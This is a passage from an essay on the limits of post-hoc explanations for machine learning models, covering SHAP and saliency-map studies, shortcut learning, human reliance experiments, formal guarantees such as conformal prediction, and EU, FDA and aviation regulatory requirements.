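An impossibility theorem does not measure how often people go wrong in practice, as the objection says, but the claim about coherence is weaker. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so even one method can be inconsistent across retrained models.

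Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. What the user already knows about the model leaves a set of functions it could be computing, and the prediction rules out some of them. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the remaining functions could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

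| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any continuous function or tree | The tree's depth is limited |
| Nearest counterfactual | No such case among the classes studied | No extra knowledge is needed |

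If there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, the gradient at an input guarantees a minimum change in the score for a small enough step. Suppose the slope at the input is 10 and cannot change by more than 20 per unit of distance, which is true of $f$ above. Raising the feature by $t$ then raises the score by at least $10t-10t^2$, so a step of 0.1 raises it by at least 0.9. Without the limit, the slope could reverse immediately.

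These results also qualify the point about additive models, because SHAP is uninformative even for an additive model if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged. A reader who sees a smooth curve in a plot of SHAP values is assuming that the model does nothing unusual between the plotted points. That assumption is often reasonable, but the SHAP values do not establish it. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm, but they object to relying on such explanations when a person's treatment or legal rights are at stake.

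### Shortcuts that explanations revealed

The most persuasive evidence in favour of explanations is that they have revealed models relying on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with the task. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed in relevance maps in 2019 that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Researchers often call relying on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues.

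In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans before training, and doing so here raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Relevance propagation showed that the networks relied heavily on the outline of the brain, which the software had made sharper.

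The researchers then turned the scans into pure black and white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue but kept its shape. Networks trained on these images were still 78.1% to 81.6% accurate when the skull had been removed. Texture was therefore hardly necessary, which supports the interpretation of the relevance maps. But the test used retrained networks, so it does not prove that the original ones ignored texture. The outline may also contain real medical information, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. A more direct test would be to process the same scan with different skull-removal software and see whether the prediction changes.

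*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some models classified COVID-19 just as well. Those models must have been using something other than the lungs, and the experiment showed this directly, without a saliency map.

### False alarms and missed shortcuts

A map that highlights a suspicious object does not prove that the model relies on that object. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help to distinguish them. In the third, there were no watermarks in training.

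Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on every test set.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. The researchers tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation. For all three groups of networks, the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Between the two groups trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector that did not use the network gave similar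 pictures.

A network may have to process a watermark to detect the animal underneath, so a map can justifiably assign the watermark some importance even when it is not a clue. A user therefore cannot infer a shortcut from the map. Clark and colleagues conclude that earlier successes may have been partly coincidental, because the objects that revealed the answer were also visually prominent.

The opposite error, missing a real shortcut, is harder to notice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed to the associated class. They compared models for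 which this happened more than 85% of the time with models for which it happened less than 10% of the time.

Attribution maps usually highlighted a visible cue when the researchers knew about it and inspected images that contained it. But the maps also tended to highlight the cue in models that did not use it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median answers for a model that relied on a shortcut.

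| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of human concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting the model. They rejected it only when they knew which concept to look for and had an explanation that tested for that concept by name.

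*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown shortcuts, but in forms that people cannot see. It therefore disputes the claim that the explanations themselves are uninformative. Software that compares many explanations might detect shortcuts that people miss. One such method groups the attribution maps of a whole data set and looks for unusual clusters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of individual training images, and report finding shortcuts that ordinary attribution missed.

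People may be unable to see some cues even with a perfect map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it. A map that highlighted the lungs would look reasonable to a doctor even if the network were using such a signal there.

### From inspected cases to future ones

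Suppose all 50 of the hospital's saliency maps really do show good reasons. If the hospital chose the 50 X-rays at random, it can be 95% confident that the model uses a bad reason in fewer than 5.8% of similar cases. This calculation does not apply to patients from another hospital, and it does not apply at all if someone picked the 50 X-rays because they made good illustrations.

Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, describe a pneumonia model that performed well where its developers trained it but failed to generalise to other hospitals. This was partly because it had learned to recognise X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals often use for severely ill patients. The study also showed that a model could identify an image's hospital system with over 99.9% accuracy.

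Günther and colleagues prove that if single explanations are uninformative, any finite number of them combined is uninformative too, although they leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are only probable. Analysts often discard a feature if its average absolute SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake, because a model can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real case. Discarding a feature with a small average is safe if the average also covers artificial cases that combine feature values from different real ones.

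If the inspected cases represent future ones and the hospital knows the correct diagnoses, it can measure how often the model is right. A model that is right in 950 of 1,000 random cases has an accuracy of 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Explanations can add the most when conditions are likely to change. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the networks that used the watermark scored highest on new images with the same watermark pattern, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked them first. Someone who saw a suspicious map might have tested the networks on images without the pattern.

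### Whether explanations improve people's reliance on AI

People benefit from an AI system's advice if they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received one overall piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice for each type of data. But the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. They made people more likely to follow advice, and the size of this effect did not differ measurably with whether the advice was right or wrong.

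If a system is usually right, greater trust alone can raise the overall score for appropriate reliance. Suppose its advice is right 80% of the time, and people follow 70% of both the right and the wrong advice. They rely on it appropriately in 62% of cases. If they follow 75% instead, this rises to 65%, even though they are no better at spotting errors and now accept more of them.

Other recent experiments found little benefit or some harm:

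- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely on predictions more. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and people's accuracy did not change meaningfully.
- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.
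- In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians became significantly more confident with an interpretable system, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. With only 16 clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Showing people a system's confidence has mixed effects. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores made them trust the system more, but they relied on it too much and their diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Because people respond to displayed confidence, a badly calibrated score can do harm.

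Explaining a system's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident people are in their decisions or how much they rely on the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high. But their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with an explanation of the uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict and 5.78 with neither. How much they said they relied on the system did not differ significantly either.

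These studies cover different tasks and kinds of explanation, so some format may still work. But the fourth premise needs evidence from the people who will use the system, and an increase in their confidence or trust does not count as evidence for it.

### Why bad reasons count for more than good ones

Explanations are better for showing that a model is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable. One suspicion confirmed by a test is enough to show that a model uses a cue it should not use, but showing that it uses no such cue would require ruling out every possible one, including cues that nobody has thought of or that people cannot see.

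To illustrate the difference, suppose 30% of models of a certain kind use a shortcut. Inspecting explanations flags 40% of those models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Result of the inspection | Chance that the model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Before inspection | 30% |
| No alarm | 22% |
| Alarm | 63% |

If an inspection finds no shortcut, the chance that the model relies on one falls only from 30% to 22%, because the inspection misses most shortcuts. If it does flag a shortcut, the chance rises to 63%, which is a good reason to investigate but still leaves a 37% chance of a false alarm.

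An intervention can largely settle whether a model depends on a suspected cue. The tester changes the cue, leaves the rest of the input alone and sees whether the prediction changes. For example, the tester can add a hospital tag to an X-ray. If the diagnosis repeatedly changes with the tag, the model depends on it, whatever the saliency map highlights. The tester should also try a neutral mark of similar size, in case the model reacts to any unfamiliar object.

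A model confirmed to rely on a bad reason can still be accurate. The cat and dog networks did well as long as the watermark remained a clue. Their reliance on it shows that their accuracy depends on a condition that may not last. In other cases, such as a lending model that uses race, the reason is unacceptable even if it predicts well.

### What formal guarantees cover

Formal methods avoid some of these weaknesses because they prove a statement about the model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues for this approach with examples in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters.

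This can happen even in a small model with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the output is 4 if $x_2=0$ and 0 if $x_2=1$. At the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output whatever the value of $x_2$, so an abductive explanation contains only $x_1$. SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ an attribution of −0.5. These numbers correctly divide the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 1.5. They are misleading only if the reader takes them to show which feature determines the output at this input.

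Logical explanations, robustness certificates and conformal prediction guarantee different things:

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | The prediction stays the same if the listed features do | An exact search of the stated region | The prediction may be wrong, or the listed features may be a shortcut |
| Robustness certificate | No change within a stated distance alters the prediction | The stated norm and distance | The prediction may be wrong, and larger or different changes may alter it |
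| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true label in, say, 90% of cases on average | New cases come from the same source as the reserved examples | Coverage may be poor for some groups, and sets may be too large to use |

The nearest counterfactual connects the first two methods to the earlier theorem. If it lies at distance 2, no closer input changes the prediction, so finding the nearest counterfactual certifies robustness up to that distance. An ordinary counterfactual search does not prove that its result is the nearest, so it gives no such guarantee.

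Only conformal prediction guarantees anything about the true label, because only it uses correct labels. The guarantee is for average coverage, which can be high even when coverage for one group is very low. For example, if its prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of patients in one group and 45% in another, and the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, overall coverage is 90%. A hospital can check for this by measuring coverage separately for each group it knows about.

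### What the law and regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets separate transparency and performance requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in lending, recruitment and medicine. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect its performance. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps users explain the output. The article does not prescribe any explanation method, such as SHAP or saliency maps.

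Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but sets no numerical threshold. A provider cannot meet this requirement with explanations alone, and an accurate system must still meet Article 13.

Both articles were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

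Medical regulators rely mainly on measured performance. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The evidence included a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The system correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. In their 2021 principles for machine learning, the agency and the Canadian and British regulators call for test data independent of the training data and tests under clinically relevant conditions. They also ask developers to consider how well people and the model perform together, which the reliance experiments measure.

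In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. Applicants must also provide evidence that the model performs well on new data and remains stable when inputs vary. The agency asks for explanations too, partly so that crews can understand the system's output in time to act on it, but it treats them as an addition to this evidence.
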